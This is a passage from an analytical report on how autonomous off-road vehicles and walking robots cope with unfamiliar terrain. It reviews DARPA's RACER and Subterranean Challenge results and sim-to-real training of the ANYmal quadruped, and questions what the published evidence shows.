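Next, the software labels the ground the vehicle has crossed with a roughness score. It calculates the score from how strongly the vehicle shakes at certain frequencies, as measured by motion sensors and sensors on the suspension. To choose the frequencies and weights, the researchers had a passenger rate the ride from 0 to 1 on various surfaces and fitted the score to the ratings. Whenever a tyre rolls over a cell of the map, the software stores the cell's appearance, the vehicle's speed and the roughness score. When the memory is full, it deletes an example of the most common kind of ground and speed, so that a long drive on a smooth trail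 doesn't displace the examples from a few seconds on gravel.

To predict the roughness of ground ahead, SALON uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that compares a new case with stored ones and estimates both a value and how uncertain it is. If a cell looks like grass that the vehicle has often crossed, the uncertainty is small. If it looks like nothing in memory, the uncertainty is large. The software then computes a risk-adjusted cost:

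R = μ + s · φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

In this formula, μ is the predicted roughness, s is the uncertainty, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The result is the average roughness in the worst 1 − α of cases, and the user chooses α. (The paper defines the uncertainty term as the variance, but the standard formula uses the standard deviation, as here.) Suppose that a familiar patch and an unfamiliar one both have a predicted roughness of 0.2, with an uncertainty of 0.02 for the familiar patch and 0.15 for the unfamiliar one. With α at 0.9, the fraction is about 1.75, so the result is 0.24 for the familiar patch and 0.46 for the unfamiliar one, and the vehicle will take the familiar patch if it can.

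SALON sets speed limits from the same memory by predicting how fast the vehicle can cross a cell without exceeding a chosen roughness. It has no data from high speeds at first, so it starts with a low limit and raises it while the ride stays smoother than expected.

A vehicle can't learn about obstacles such as trees by driving into them, so a person clicks once on an example of each common obstacle, and the software permanently stores that appearance as very rough. To catch rare obstacles, the software treats any cell whose appearance is far from all the clusters as impassable. On the test site, this method detected a smashed television in the bushes.

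Barbed wire would probably be harder to detect, because the vision features have low spatial resolution and thin wire could blend into the grass behind it. Like the learning methods in LAGR, SALON can't detect a hazard that looks ordinary, such as a ditch under long grass.

### Five laps

Sivaprakasam and colleagues compared SALON with four other systems on an all-terrain vehicle, over five laps of a figure-eight course. One system judged ground by its shape. GANav sorted the image into terrain types, with hand-set penalties for crossing each. HDIF, an earlier system, learned to estimate roughness but did not adapt during the drive. Velociraptor learned beforehand, inferring penalties from how people drive. A safety driver intervened when the vehicle was about to damage itself, and the researchers separately counted poor route choices, such as crossing rough grass beside a trail.

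| System | Interventions, laps 1–5 | Total | Poor route choices | Mean speed (m/s) | Mean roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 3, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 23 | 7 | 4.7 | 0.27 |
| GANav | 4, 6, 4, 4, 4 | 22 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| HDIF | 3, 6, 3, 3, 4 | 19 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.23 |
| Velociraptor | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
| SALON, roughness limit 0.2 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.17 |
| SALON, roughness limit 0.4 | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.23 |

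SALON needed far fewer interventions than the first three systems, but its results were much closer to Velociraptor's. With the stricter limit, SALON had three interventions to Velociraptor's four and drove 25% more slowly. With the looser limit, it had the same number as Velociraptor and was 8% slower. Sivaprakasam and colleagues write that SALON beat the others on everything except speed, but that is true only with the stricter limit, and a difference of one intervention is weak evidence. The more interesting result is that SALON roughly matched systems that had learned from 100 to 1,000 times as much data.

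The first lap matters most for transfer. On that lap, SALON needed two interventions in each setting, while Velociraptor needed one. The stricter version of SALON needed none by the third lap, after learning from the same ground on earlier laps. This shows that SALON adapted, but not that it would have needed no help on a different hillside.

### From Pittsburgh to California and back

*Learning-on-the-Drive* comes closer to measuring transfer between regions. DARPA also sponsored this Carnegie Mellon work, though Chen and colleagues do not mention RACER. Their system, ALTER, updates LAGR's near-to-far learning. It measures the height, slope and flatness of nearby ground with lidar instead of stereo cameras, and learns to estimate the difficulty of terrain up to 100 metres ahead.

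The researchers recorded drives in dark-green forest around Pittsburgh and on dry yellow hills near San Luis Obispo, California. They scored a model trained in one region on terrain from the other, then scored it again after 45 seconds of local learning. The score measures the overlap between the model's terrain classes and a person's labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Test drive | Where the model had learned | Without adaptation | After 45 seconds | Lidar alone |
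|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1 | hills | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Forest 2 | hills | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Hills 1 | forest | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Hills 2 | forest | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Models transferred much better from the hills to the forest than from the forest to the hills. The model trained in the hills did fairly well in the forest before any adaptation, while the model trained in the forest did so badly in the hills that plain lidar, with no learned model, scored twice as high. An official who had seen only the move into the forest would have concluded that the software transfers well.

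The 45 seconds of learning nearly closed the gap, but adapting to new terrain can also make a model less accurate on terrain it learned earlier. ALTER keeps several models and uses whichever suits the current scenery. In the first 15 seconds after a switch between forest and hills, it scored 0.64 in both directions, while a version with only one model scored 0.39 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. All these scores measure how accurately the software labels images from four short recordings. ALTER did not drive the vehicle in this comparison, so the scores can't be converted into interventions per mile.

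### Predicting how the vehicle will move

At high speed, a vehicle needs more than a perfect map of the terrain, because the same steering command produces a different path on wet grass than on a road. The vehicle's controller typically predicts where many possible sequences of commands would take it, then compares them. If the predictions come from a model trained on another surface, the vehicle will slide off its planned path.

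*Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a one-fifth-scale truck. The researchers first trained their model, OptCar, on about two million short simulated drives with many vehicles and terrains, then on about five minutes each of real driving on road, gravel, grass and mulch. They also used each real recording to calibrate a simple physics model of the truck, which generated extra examples of skidding that would be risky to collect. During a drive, OptCar estimates how the truck is currently responding from its last five seconds of motion.

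For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on 30 minutes of road driving alone. On the road at 6 m/s, this specialist strayed 9 cm from its planned path on average, slightly less than OptCar's 11 cm. The results on a wet, grassy slope depended on speed:

| Speed on wet grass | Road specialist's error | OptCar's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.3 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 4 m/s | 14.6 cm | 4.4 cm |
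| 6 m/s | 115 cm | 63 cm |

On grass at 2 m/s, the road model and OptCar did not differ meaningfully, so a tester might have approved the road model for use there. At 4 m/s, the road model's error was more than three times OptCar's. A slow trial in a new place is therefore poor evidence about fast driving there. OptCar's own error at 6 m/s was about six times as large on the grass as on the road, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the courses differed in size and slope.

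Rana and colleagues also had the truck pull a cart, something absent from the training data, and OptCar followed its path better than the methods it was compared with at every speed. They caution that OptCar depends on conditions staying within the range of its training, because it does not change its model during the drive. It also uses only the truck's recent motion, so it can't respond to ice until the wheels are on it.

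A model that looks ahead could avoid that delay. In *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026) describe a Carnegie Mellon model that combines recent motion with a map of the ground ahead, and checks the map again at each step of the predicted path. They trained it on 2.2 hours of driving at one site in spring, summer and autumn. The test data included deep snow and thick ice, as well as a second site with steeper hills than any in the training data. On snow, the model's prediction error was 17.1% lower than the best alternative's. None of the models had trained on snow, so the comparison shows which one predicted best there, but not how much accuracy it lost because of the winter conditions.

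Nye and colleagues also propose a way to choose harder tests. Most off-road driving is easy, so an average over a long drive can hide the moments when a model fails. They search the data for cases where nearly the same commands at nearly the same speed led to very different paths, for instance on flat dirt, downhill and on ice, and score the models on those cases. A tester with only a few days at a new site could use this method to decide where to drive.

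### From weeks to a day

DARPA's closing account of RACER calls the perception software the program's most significant accomplishment and emphasises how quickly it adapts. Young says retraining a model for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day.

DARPA published no data with the claim. Young did not name the terrain, say how much local driving the day required or compare performance before and after retraining. He ran the programme, and the article closes with an appeal to private investors, so his word alone is not enough. Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* reports that DARPA's last experiment validated the rapid retraining, but DARPA claims only that the experiment proved the perception architecture.

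That experiment is weak evidence in any case, because it took place at Fort Irwin, like the first and third. The programme had by then been gathering experience in that desert for years, so a quick adjustment there would be little guide to how long the software needs in a Norwegian forest.

The claim is still believable for parts of the software. ALTER adapted its terrain perception in 45 seconds, and OptCar needed only minutes of driving per surface, plus computing time. But a vehicle is ready for new terrain only when all its parts are, and getting from arrival to safe use involves more than a day of computing. Somebody first has to collect data by driving there, which may be impossible if the enemy holds the ground. After retraining, somebody has to check that the new version drives well on both the new terrain and the old, which could easily take longer than the retraining itself.

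Retraining time can therefore mislead unless the tester also reports the amount of local data and the performance before and after. A system that finishes retraining within a day but is still unsafe has not adapted.

Before the Texas experiment, Young told AFCEA that he wanted to learn how fast the teams could update their models in a new environment. The two teams arrived with no local data and worked on their software on site. DARPA may already have records of speeds and interventions for each Texas run. Listed in order, these records would show how well the vehicles drove before they adapted and how many days the improvement took.

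## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge: tunnels, buildings and caves

DARPA published too few RACER results to compare sites. It published far more about the Subterranean Challenge (SubT), an $82 million competition that it ran from 2018 to 2021 and organised by type of environment. It planned separate events in man-made tunnels, urban structures and natural caves, then a final course that combined all three. Every team's score in every event is public, so results can be compared across environments, but the comparison is an imperfect test of transfer, mainly because the teams kept rebuilding their robots between events.

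### The task

Each team sent robots into an underground course it had never seen, to look for objects such as mannequins (standing in for survivors), mobile phones, backpacks and fire extinguishers. According to DARPA's *SubT*, a team earned one point for each report that correctly identified the type of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. Each team could submit only a fixed number of reports, which discouraged guessing.

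GPS doesn't work underground, so a robot has to estimate its position from its own movement and its sensors, and small errors add up with distance. Rock also blocks radio. Many robots dropped small relay radios behind them, but beyond the last relay a robot had to explore alone and come back into range to report what it had found, and its findings didn't count if it broke down first.

Only one member of each team, the human supervisor, could manage the robots during a run. In a parallel virtual competition, DARPA ran the teams' software on simulated robots in simulated worlds, with no human supervisor.

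### Two mines and a power plant

Eleven teams entered the Tunnel Circuit in August 2019, in two Pittsburgh mines. According to DARPA's *Rolling, Walking, Flying, and Floating, SubT Challenge Teams Traverse the Tunnel Circuit* (2019), each team had two one-hour runs on each of two courses, with 20 objects to find per course, and its final score was the sum of its better scores on the two courses. Explorer, a team from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State, scored 25 out of 40. CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, came second with 11.

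CSIRO Data61, an Australian team, scored 7. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), the team's own account, attributes this to an unreliable mesh network, in which each radio passes on the others' messages. At an earlier practice event, one tunnel narrowed to less than two metres wide within 30 metres of the entrance, and the team's drone could go no further.

CERBERUS, an international team of universities and companies, scored 5 points. It struggled to get its many parts to work together, according to *CERBERUS* (2022). Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) recall in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that the team's walking robots managed only 0.3 m/s and that the supervisor had to tell each one where to go and how to get there.

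The Urban Circuit followed in February 2020, in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Elma, Washington. The plant had several floors, and teams whose robots could travel between them found more objects, SubT's manager Timothy Chung said in DARPA (2020). CoSTAR won with 16 points, and Explorer came second with 11. CoSTAR had just added Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots, which could climb stairs, and its four robots covered 2.3 km in total, according to *NeBula* (2021).

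By then, CSIRO Data61 had changed its radios, its ground vehicles and how its robots divided the work. Each robot built a map using data from all the robots and prioritized areas away from the other robots. CSIRO Data61 scored 9, and CERBERUS, whose robots now walked at 0.45 m/s, scored 7.

### No physical cave event

DARPA planned a Cave Circuit for August 2020, but because of the pandemic it held only the virtual version, in November. The teams with physical robots had to find their own caves. CSIRO Data61 staged an event at Chillagoe in Queensland, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 70 flights in which CoSTAR tested one drone's positioning software in the Los Angeles subway and a Kentucky cave. The software sorted the surroundings into five classes, from "super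 narrow" to "super wide", and adjusted its settings to match.

CERBERUS tested in a different place each month to avoid tuning its robots to one site. The team listed 86 days of testing at 15 sites in four countries over the whole competition. Only two of those days were at sites it classed purely as caves, and eight more were at mixed tunnel and cave sites, so the team knew caves much less well than mines.

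### The mixed course

The final took place in September 2021 in the Mega Cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. A sloping tunnel led to three openings, one each for the tunnel, urban and cave sections. Teams had one scored hour to find 40 objects and could submit up to 45 reports. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23, and CERBERUS won because it had reported its last object slightly earlier.

This was the best test of transfer in the competition, because the same robots had to handle all three environments within an hour and teams could not rebuild them partway through. CERBERUS used a single walking controller throughout, and none of its four walking robots fell. The robot it first sent into the tunnel section found 8 of the scored objects, the one first sent into the urban section found 6, and the two first sent into the cave section together found 9. These figures are only a rough breakdown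 by environment, since robots could move between sections.

Teams knew something about the cavern before the final because each had two practice runs there on the preceding days. DARPA rearranged the course each time and did not let teams reuse their maps, but CERBERUS still learned that the entrance was narrow, and it adjusted its gas and Bluetooth detectors after the first run.

A good deal went wrong even for the winning team, CERBERUS. The urban section began with a long, white, featureless corridor. The team's software merged the robots' maps by matching visual landmarks, but it found few in the corridor and matched many of them wrongly. The merged map was skewed, so the supervisor relied mainly on each robot's own estimate of its position. Laser sensors also had difficulty, because a smooth corridor produces the same readings however far along it the robot has walked.

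DARPA had also added moving obstacles, including a hidden mechanism that closed an opening after a robot had stepped through. Two of the CERBERUS robots tried to retrace their steps, found the way blocked and kept trying. Only the supervisor could cancel the command to go back. One robot was within radio range, so he sent it elsewhere. The other was out of range and stayed stuck for the rest of the hour, and he didn't know it was still working. The team had prepared for lost radio contact and had a routine for robots in trouble, but the routine failed when a robot's path was blocked and its signal was lost at the same time.

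Another fault used up the supervisor's time. CERBERUS had set its carbon dioxide alarm at 1,500 parts per million, half DARPA's figure, to detect leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes.

Some of the lost performance came from not knowing how big the course would be. CERBERUS made its laser maps coarser so that a large course wouldn't overload the onboard computers. The course turned out to be small enough for the finer setting, which estimated the robots' movements more accurately when the team reprocessed the data.

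CERBERUS used all 45 of its reports to score 23 points, so 22 reports earned nothing and 17 objects went unfound. A real rescue party with the same results would have wasted 22 reports and missed up to 17 people or clues.

### Did the rankings carry over?

These are the physical scores of the eight finalists, with the final scores from DARPA (2021). CTU-CRAS-NORLAB is a Czech-Canadian team and MARBLE is based at the University of Colorado.

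| Team | Tunnel, 2019 | Urban, 2020 | Final, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 25 | 11 | 17 |
| CoSTAR | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| MARBLE | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| CSIRO Data61 | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| CERBERUS | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Robotika | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 69 | 63 | 105 |

Explorer, CoSTAR and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB took the top three places in both circuits. In the final they came fourth, fifth and sixth, behind three teams they had beaten twice.

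Rank correlation measures how similar the teams' order was in two events. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these eight teams, it is 0.79 between Tunnel and Urban, 0.24 between Tunnel and the final, and 0.21 between Urban and the final. With eight teams, anything between about −0.74 and 0.74 could easily be chance. Most of the weak agreement with the final comes from Robotika and Coordinated Robotics, which finished last in the final and had never done well. Among the other six teams, the correlation between Tunnel and the final is −0.77.

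After the first two events, an army buying robots would have had seemingly good evidence for choosing Explorer or CoSTAR, which had done well in two quite different environments. The order changed in the final, but changes to the robots may have been the reason, rather than the new environment. The two circuits were six months apart, while the teams had another nineteen months to prepare for the final. CERBERUS replaced its walking robots with a stronger model and raised their speed to 0.7 m/s. In 2019, only two of the eleven teams had relied mainly on legged robots, and both did poorly. By the final, all of the top six used them. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB won DARPA funding for the final and bought better hardware with it, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), but still dropped from third to sixth.

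Luck probably mattered as well. In the circuits, only the better run on each course counted, so a team could recover from a bad run, but the final had only one run. Even in the Urban Circuit, Explorer and CoSTAR were tied before the last run (Spice, 2020, *Team Explorer Finishes Second In DARPA Competition*).

The sequence is therefore better evidence about the teams than about their robots. CERBERUS's rise from sixth to first suggests that the team was good at adapting its robots, given a year and a half and plenty of money. We don't know how its 2019 robots would have done in Louisville.

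### Why the scores can't be subtracted

Explorer scored 25 in the mines and 11 in the power plant, but the 14-point difference doesn't measure how much the move indoors hurt its performance. The difficulty of scoring a point also depended on how well DARPA hid the objects, how far apart they were and how much of the course a robot could reach within an hour. A CoSTAR member said the team scored almost all its Urban points in the last 20 minutes of each run, according to Caltech's *Team CoSTAR Takes First Place in Underground Robot Competition*. If DARPA had allowed 40 minutes instead of 60, the winning team would have scored almost nothing with the same robots.

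The totals in the table show the same problem. The eight teams together scored 69, then 63, then 105, although the final allowed only one run. Either the teams had improved or the final course was easier, and the scores don't show which. LAGR dealt with this by running the same baseline software on every course. DARPA could similarly have kept one set of robots unchanged from 2019 and sent it through each new course.

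Dividing each team's score by the total for all teams partly corrects for differences in difficulty between events. Explorer's share fell from 36% to 17% and then 16%, while CERBERUS's rose from 7% to 11% and then 22%. But a share only compares a team with its rivals, so Explorer's share could have fallen even if its robots improved.

A single score also does not show why a team lost points. *Team Explorer Places Fourth in DARPA SubT Challenge* (Aupperlee, 2021) reports that Explorer's robots mapped nearly the whole of the final course, yet the team found fewer than half of the objects. The robots could evidently get around, so the team must have lost most of its points in recognising objects, locating them or getting the reports out. Each of those problems needs a different fix before the next environment.

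### Simulation as a predictor

Rankings were steadier in the virtual competition. Coordinated Robotics won the first event with 50 points, according to DARPA's *Teams Complete SubT Challenge Virtual Tunnel Circuit* (2019), and never finished below third in the other three. For the nine virtual finalists, the rank correlation between the Cave Circuit and the final is 0.68, compared with 0.21 between the last physical circuit and the physical final. This is partly because virtual scores combined runs on several courses (eight in the Urban and Cave circuits), so one unlucky run mattered less. Simulated robots also avoided some physical accidents, such as when one of CERBERUS's robots caught a foot in a railway track. The virtual Cave Circuit and final were also only ten months apart.

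Predicting a simulated result from another simulated result is of limited use to anyone who has to send real robots underground. Four teams entered both finals, and all four had also entered the virtual Cave Circuit, whose scores DARPA (2020) lists:

| Team | Virtual caves, 2020 | Virtual final, 2021 | Physical final, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Robotics | 169 | 212 | 2 |
| Robotika | 122 | 135 | 2 |
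| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 90 | 215 | 7 |
| MARBLE | 3 | 30 | 18 |

Coordinated Robotics won the virtual cave competition but found only two of the 40 objects in the real final. MARBLE tied for last among sixteen teams in the virtual caves but came third in the real final. Anyone who had used the virtual results in place of the cancelled cave event would have ranked these teams in the wrong order.

The comparison covers only four teams, and it isn't a clean measure of the simulation-to-reality gap. The virtual teams had no supervisor and could pick simulated robots from a catalogue, while the physical teams had to build or buy theirs. Money mattered much more in the physical event, where the six DARPA-funded teams beat the two self-funded ones. In the virtual final, self-funded teams took the first three places. For the virtual Tunnel Circuit, DARPA lists a single person under Coordinated Robotics.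 One good programmer can evidently win in a simulator, but such a win is weak evidence that a team can keep a fleet of robots working in a cave. A proper test would run the same software on the same type of robot in both the simulator and the physical course.

DARPA built some of its simulated worlds from ready-made tiles and others from laser scans of real places. *SubTGraph* (2026) reports that virtual teams did better on the tiled worlds, where they had done most of their testing, but were still competitive on the scanned ones. The teams had particular trouble at crossroads and in long narrow corridors.

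### Since the competition

*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) treats SubT as a key demonstration that four-legged robots had matured. It also says they still need more advanced autonomy for caves and battlefields, where radio links are unreliable. Explorer's positioning software has continued to develop, but *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) still describes working reliably and efficiently in large underground spaces as an open challenge, mainly because robots can carry only limited computing power and memory.

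Some researchers have made the task easier instead. Gao and Awuah-Offei (2026), in *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines*, argue that a working mine needs robots that can reliably repeat trips through known passages, and that exploration is of little use there. They put Explorer's route planner on a Spot robot with a small computer and tested it in a teaching mine in Missouri. The robot reached its goal without human help in all 20 trials, covering 717 metres in total.

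Before the trials, however, a person had driven the robot through the mine once to map it, so the trials took place in a familiar environment. The mapped area measured only about 60 by 30 metres. If the 20 trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%. The true bound is higher because they all took place in one mine with four goals. The result suggests that one guided trip may be enough to prepare the robot for a small mine. Repeating the trials in a second mine, with the same mapping method and settings, would show whether that holds elsewhere.

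## A walking robot trained in simulation and sent outdoors

CERBERUS sent four ANYmals, four-legged robots from ETH Zurich, into the SubT final. The software that controlled their legs was trained entirely in a simulator. Simulators of the time could not model mud, snow or thick vegetation, but ANYmals have walked through all three.

Engineers train walking robots in simulation because learning to walk by trial and error takes millions of steps and many falls. The software may learn to walk in the simulator but not in the real world. The drop in performance on real hardware is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

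In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) describe an ANYmal robot that walks blind, using only its joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added depth cameras or lidar in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. Newer robots have gone further and faster, but the training method is easiest to follow in these two papers.

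### A teacher that sees and a student that feels

A neural network called a policy turns the robot's sensor readings into leg movements. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, rewarding the result of each movement and adjusting the policy to increase the reward. ANYmal received rewards mostly for moving in the commanded direction, and penalties for actions such as hitting the ground with its body or straining its motors.

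When Lee and colleagues trained a policy for a blind robot directly, the robot could not climb a slope or a step even in simulation, so they split the training into two stages.

The researchers first trained a teacher policy in simulation. At every moment, the simulator gave it the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction under the foot, the contact forces and any push on the body. With this information, the teacher learned to walk in about 12 hours on a desktop computer. It can't run on a real robot, because there is no way to supply the exact friction under the robot's feet.

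They then trained a student policy to copy the teacher using only the readings that a real ANYmal has, including a record of the last two seconds. The student's training minimises

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where a is the student's chosen movement, l is its internal summary of the ground, and the bars mark the teacher's versions. The second term pushes the student to work out from the feel of its legs what the teacher could simply look up. During this stage the student did the walking and the teacher supplied the correct movement for each situation, so the student also learned to recover from its own mistakes.

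Lee and colleagues trained another network to decode the student's internal summary, to check what information it contained. On a wet whiteboard, the estimated friction fell as soon as one foot slipped. It rose again about two seconds after the robot left the board, a delay roughly equal to the length of the student's memory.

### Harder ground and random physics

The simulated terrain consisted of rigid hills, steps and stairs. Stairs were 2 to 20 cm high, and single steps were up to 30 cm high. A program chose terrain on which the robot made progress 50% to 90% of the time, and moved to harder terrain as the policy improved. Policies trained on randomly chosen terrain performed clearly worse because they spent much of their training falling over on terrain that was too hard.

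Miki and colleagues also used domain randomization, which means varying the simulator's physics so that the real world falls somewhere within the range. They varied the masses of the body and legs, pushed the robot at random and occasionally made its feet slippery. They also corrupted the student's map of the ground. In 60% of training episodes the map had ordinary errors, in 30% it was badly offset, as it might be in deep snow, and in 10% it was useless. The student learned to use the map when it matched what the robot sensed through its legs and to ignore it otherwise.

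Lee and colleagues modelled the motors more carefully, using a separate learned model for each of the two generations of ANYmal. Each generation also had its own controller, so their results are much stronger evidence of transfer to new terrain than of transfer to a new robot body.

Randomization doesn't help if the simulator is wrong in a way the policy can exploit. Miki and colleagues first built their simulated stairs from a grid of heights, which made the vertical faces lean slightly. The policy learned to exploit the lean and then did badly on real stairs, so the researchers rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes. They found this fault because they tested on real stairs, and any fault that matters only on ground they never visited would still be in the simulator.

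### What the training protects against

Miki and colleagues state the goal of reinforcement learning as the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Each training episode takes place in a newly drawn environment, so the expectation covers the environments too:

J(π) = E_{e ~ p} [ E_{π,e} [ Σ γ^t r_t ] ]

π is the policy, and e is one simulated environment with its own terrain, friction, masses and pushes. The distribution p sets how often the simulator draws each environment. The reward at step t is r_t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

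An environment that p never produces adds nothing to J. Two policies can therefore have the same score but behave quite differently on thin ice, and training does not favor the one that stays upright. A policy that does well there does so because its network happens to extend what it learned elsewhere, which is more likely when the new ground resembles the old. The student copies the teacher on ground from the same simulator, so its training has the same limit.

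J is also an average, so maximizing it gives little protection against rare conditions, even those inside the distribution. Suppose one policy scores 100 points in 99 environments out of 100 but falls in the last and scores nothing, while another scores 98 in all of them. The averages are 99 and 98, so training selects the policy that falls.

Testers can use randomization too. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automatic domain randomization as a test-planning method, in which software generates many variations of weather, lighting, terrain and sensor noise. It warns that choosing realistic ranges takes expertise. Testers also should not just copy the developers' ranges, because passing such a test would show only that the robot's training worked.

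### Moss, mud and vegetation

Lee and colleagues tested the blind robot in a forest, comparing its new controller with an earlier one for the same machine. The new controller averaged 0.45 m/s on moss, 0.34 m/s in mud and 0.25 m/s in vegetation, and never failed. The earlier one averaged about 0.20 m/s on moss and in mud, and has no figure for vegetation. Its averages overstate its performance, because they cover only successful walking and a person set the robot upright after each failure.

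The new controller had no recorded failures, but its performance varied with the terrain. It walked 45% more slowly in vegetation than on moss and used nearly three times as much mechanical energy per metre. If a user had planned a mission from the moss figures, the robot could have run out of battery in vegetation.

Surprisingly, a policy trained only on rigid ground can walk in mud, probably because the simulator reproduced most of the effects mud has on a leg. Simulated feet slipped and caught on edges, and random forces pushed the body. When the real robot walked through dense vegetation, the network that decoded the student's summary estimated a force against the direction of travel, and the policy pushed back. The robot couldn't see, so a bush affected it much like a simulated push. The forest therefore resembled the simulator more closely in what drives the policy's decisions than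 in appearance.

Lee and colleagues also strapped a 10 kg load to the robot, 22.7% of its weight, though they had never simulated carrying one. The robot could still climb steps up to 13.4 cm high, while with the earlier controller it could not climb any. The same software drove two ANYmals through four one-hour missions in SubT's Urban Circuit without a failure.

It had one obvious weakness, which its developers state plainly: if an operator tells the blind robot to walk off a cliff, it will.

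### The Etzel hike

Miki and colleagues gave the robot a map of the ground ahead from its depth sensors and compared the new controller with the blind one. On wooden steps, with ten trials at each height, the blind controller began to fail often at 20 cm, while the new one was reliable up to 30.5 cm. The simulated terrain had included steps of up to 40 cm, so these trials tested the move from simulation to hardware, not a new kind of obstacle. On flat ground, the new controller doubled the robot's speed from 0.6 to 1.2 m/s.

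The best-known test was a 2.2 km loop on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 m of climbing, slopes of up to 38%, wet rock and tree roots. The robot finished in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner estimated for a person. It didn't fall, and it stopped only so that people could reattach a shoe and change its batteries. When the researchers covered its sensors in a separate test, it still climbed and descended two stairs, though it landed hard on the way down.

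In the SubT final, ANYmals with this controller walked more than 1,700 m without a fall. Adding the Etzel hike brings the total to 3.9 km. If falls happen independently and at a constant rate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.77 falls per kilometre, or one fall every 1.3 km. Miki and colleagues had no falls in their other deployments either, so a rate that high is unlikely, but a single hike is too short to show that falls are rare.

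The SubT final is the more useful evidence, because DARPA chose the course. The researchers chose the Etzel themselves, and although that mountain may have been new to them, they already knew mountain terrain. Outdoor experience had also shaped their simulator, whose map errors they designed to imitate sensor failures that often occur in the field.

Even with vision, the robot might step off a cliff, because its sensors can't detect the ground behind an edge and its policy treats the surface as continuing. The robot also can't free a leg from a narrow hole, which matters in places like the SubT course, where a CERBERUS robot caught a foot in a railway track.

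### Faster robots and two-legged ones

By 2026, walks of more than a kilometre on rough ground had become fairly common. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, sent a four-legged robot called HOUND across a campus and then through a forest with fallen trees and slippery leaves. HOUND reached its reported peak of 6 m/s just before landing from a jump down three steps, so that figure is a poor guide to its travel speed. *PointWalker* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that carried a 25 kg load up a mountain route. Humanoids, which fall more easily, completed long outdoor walks in *SSR* (2026) and *SOLO* (2026).

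| Robot | Route | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, 2022 | mountain loop, 120 m of climbing | 2.2 km | 78 min |
| HOUND (Kang and colleagues) | campus with stairs and ramps | 1.1 km | – |
| HOUND (Kang and colleagues) | forest | 0.34 km | – |
| Four-legged robot with load (*PointWalker*) | mountain, 200 m of climbing | 2.5 km | 46 min |
| Humanoid (*SSR*) | industrial park | 1.3 km | 40 min |
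| Humanoid (*SOLO*) | stairs, slopes and grass | 1.5 km | – |

All these policies went from simulation to the real robot without retraining. Some also faced terrain that was not in their training. The humanoid in *SSR* crossed perforated grid flooring and movable pallets, and *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) reports that a full-sized humanoid turned while on a spiral staircase of a type that was not in its simulator.

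These successes were on routes the developers picked, and they don't show how performance changes as the terrain becomes less familiar. *Watch Your Step* (2026) comes closer by testing a humanoid in simulation, both on terrain like that in its training and on terrain outside it. The success rate fell only slightly, from 84.6% to 83.1%, but the share of runs that ended in a fall rose by more than half, from 3.3% to 5.2%. A buyer who looked only at the success rate would miss this increase in the failures most likely to break the robot.

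Performance can also drop abruptly between similar staircases. *RAIWAY* (2026) reports that a blind robot with wheels on its two legs completed 11 round trips in a row on a staircase with 14 cm steps, but succeeded in 3 of 10 trials on 15 cm steps. The robot also climbed faster in those three trials, so the extra centimetre may not fully explain the drop.

### Walking and deciding where to walk

One objection to drawing wider lessons from ANYmal is that walking may be an unusually easy skill to transfer. The physics of walking is the same in Switzerland and Kentucky, and a few quantities such as slope, friction and softness describe most of what a foot meets. Judging where it is safe to go may be harder to transfer, because it depends on identifying what lies ahead, and a lake, a building site and a minefield have little in common. The same difference applies to other machines. DSIAC, a US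 defence information centre, gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where the surroundings are dramatically different. The physics of flight is presumably much the same in both places.

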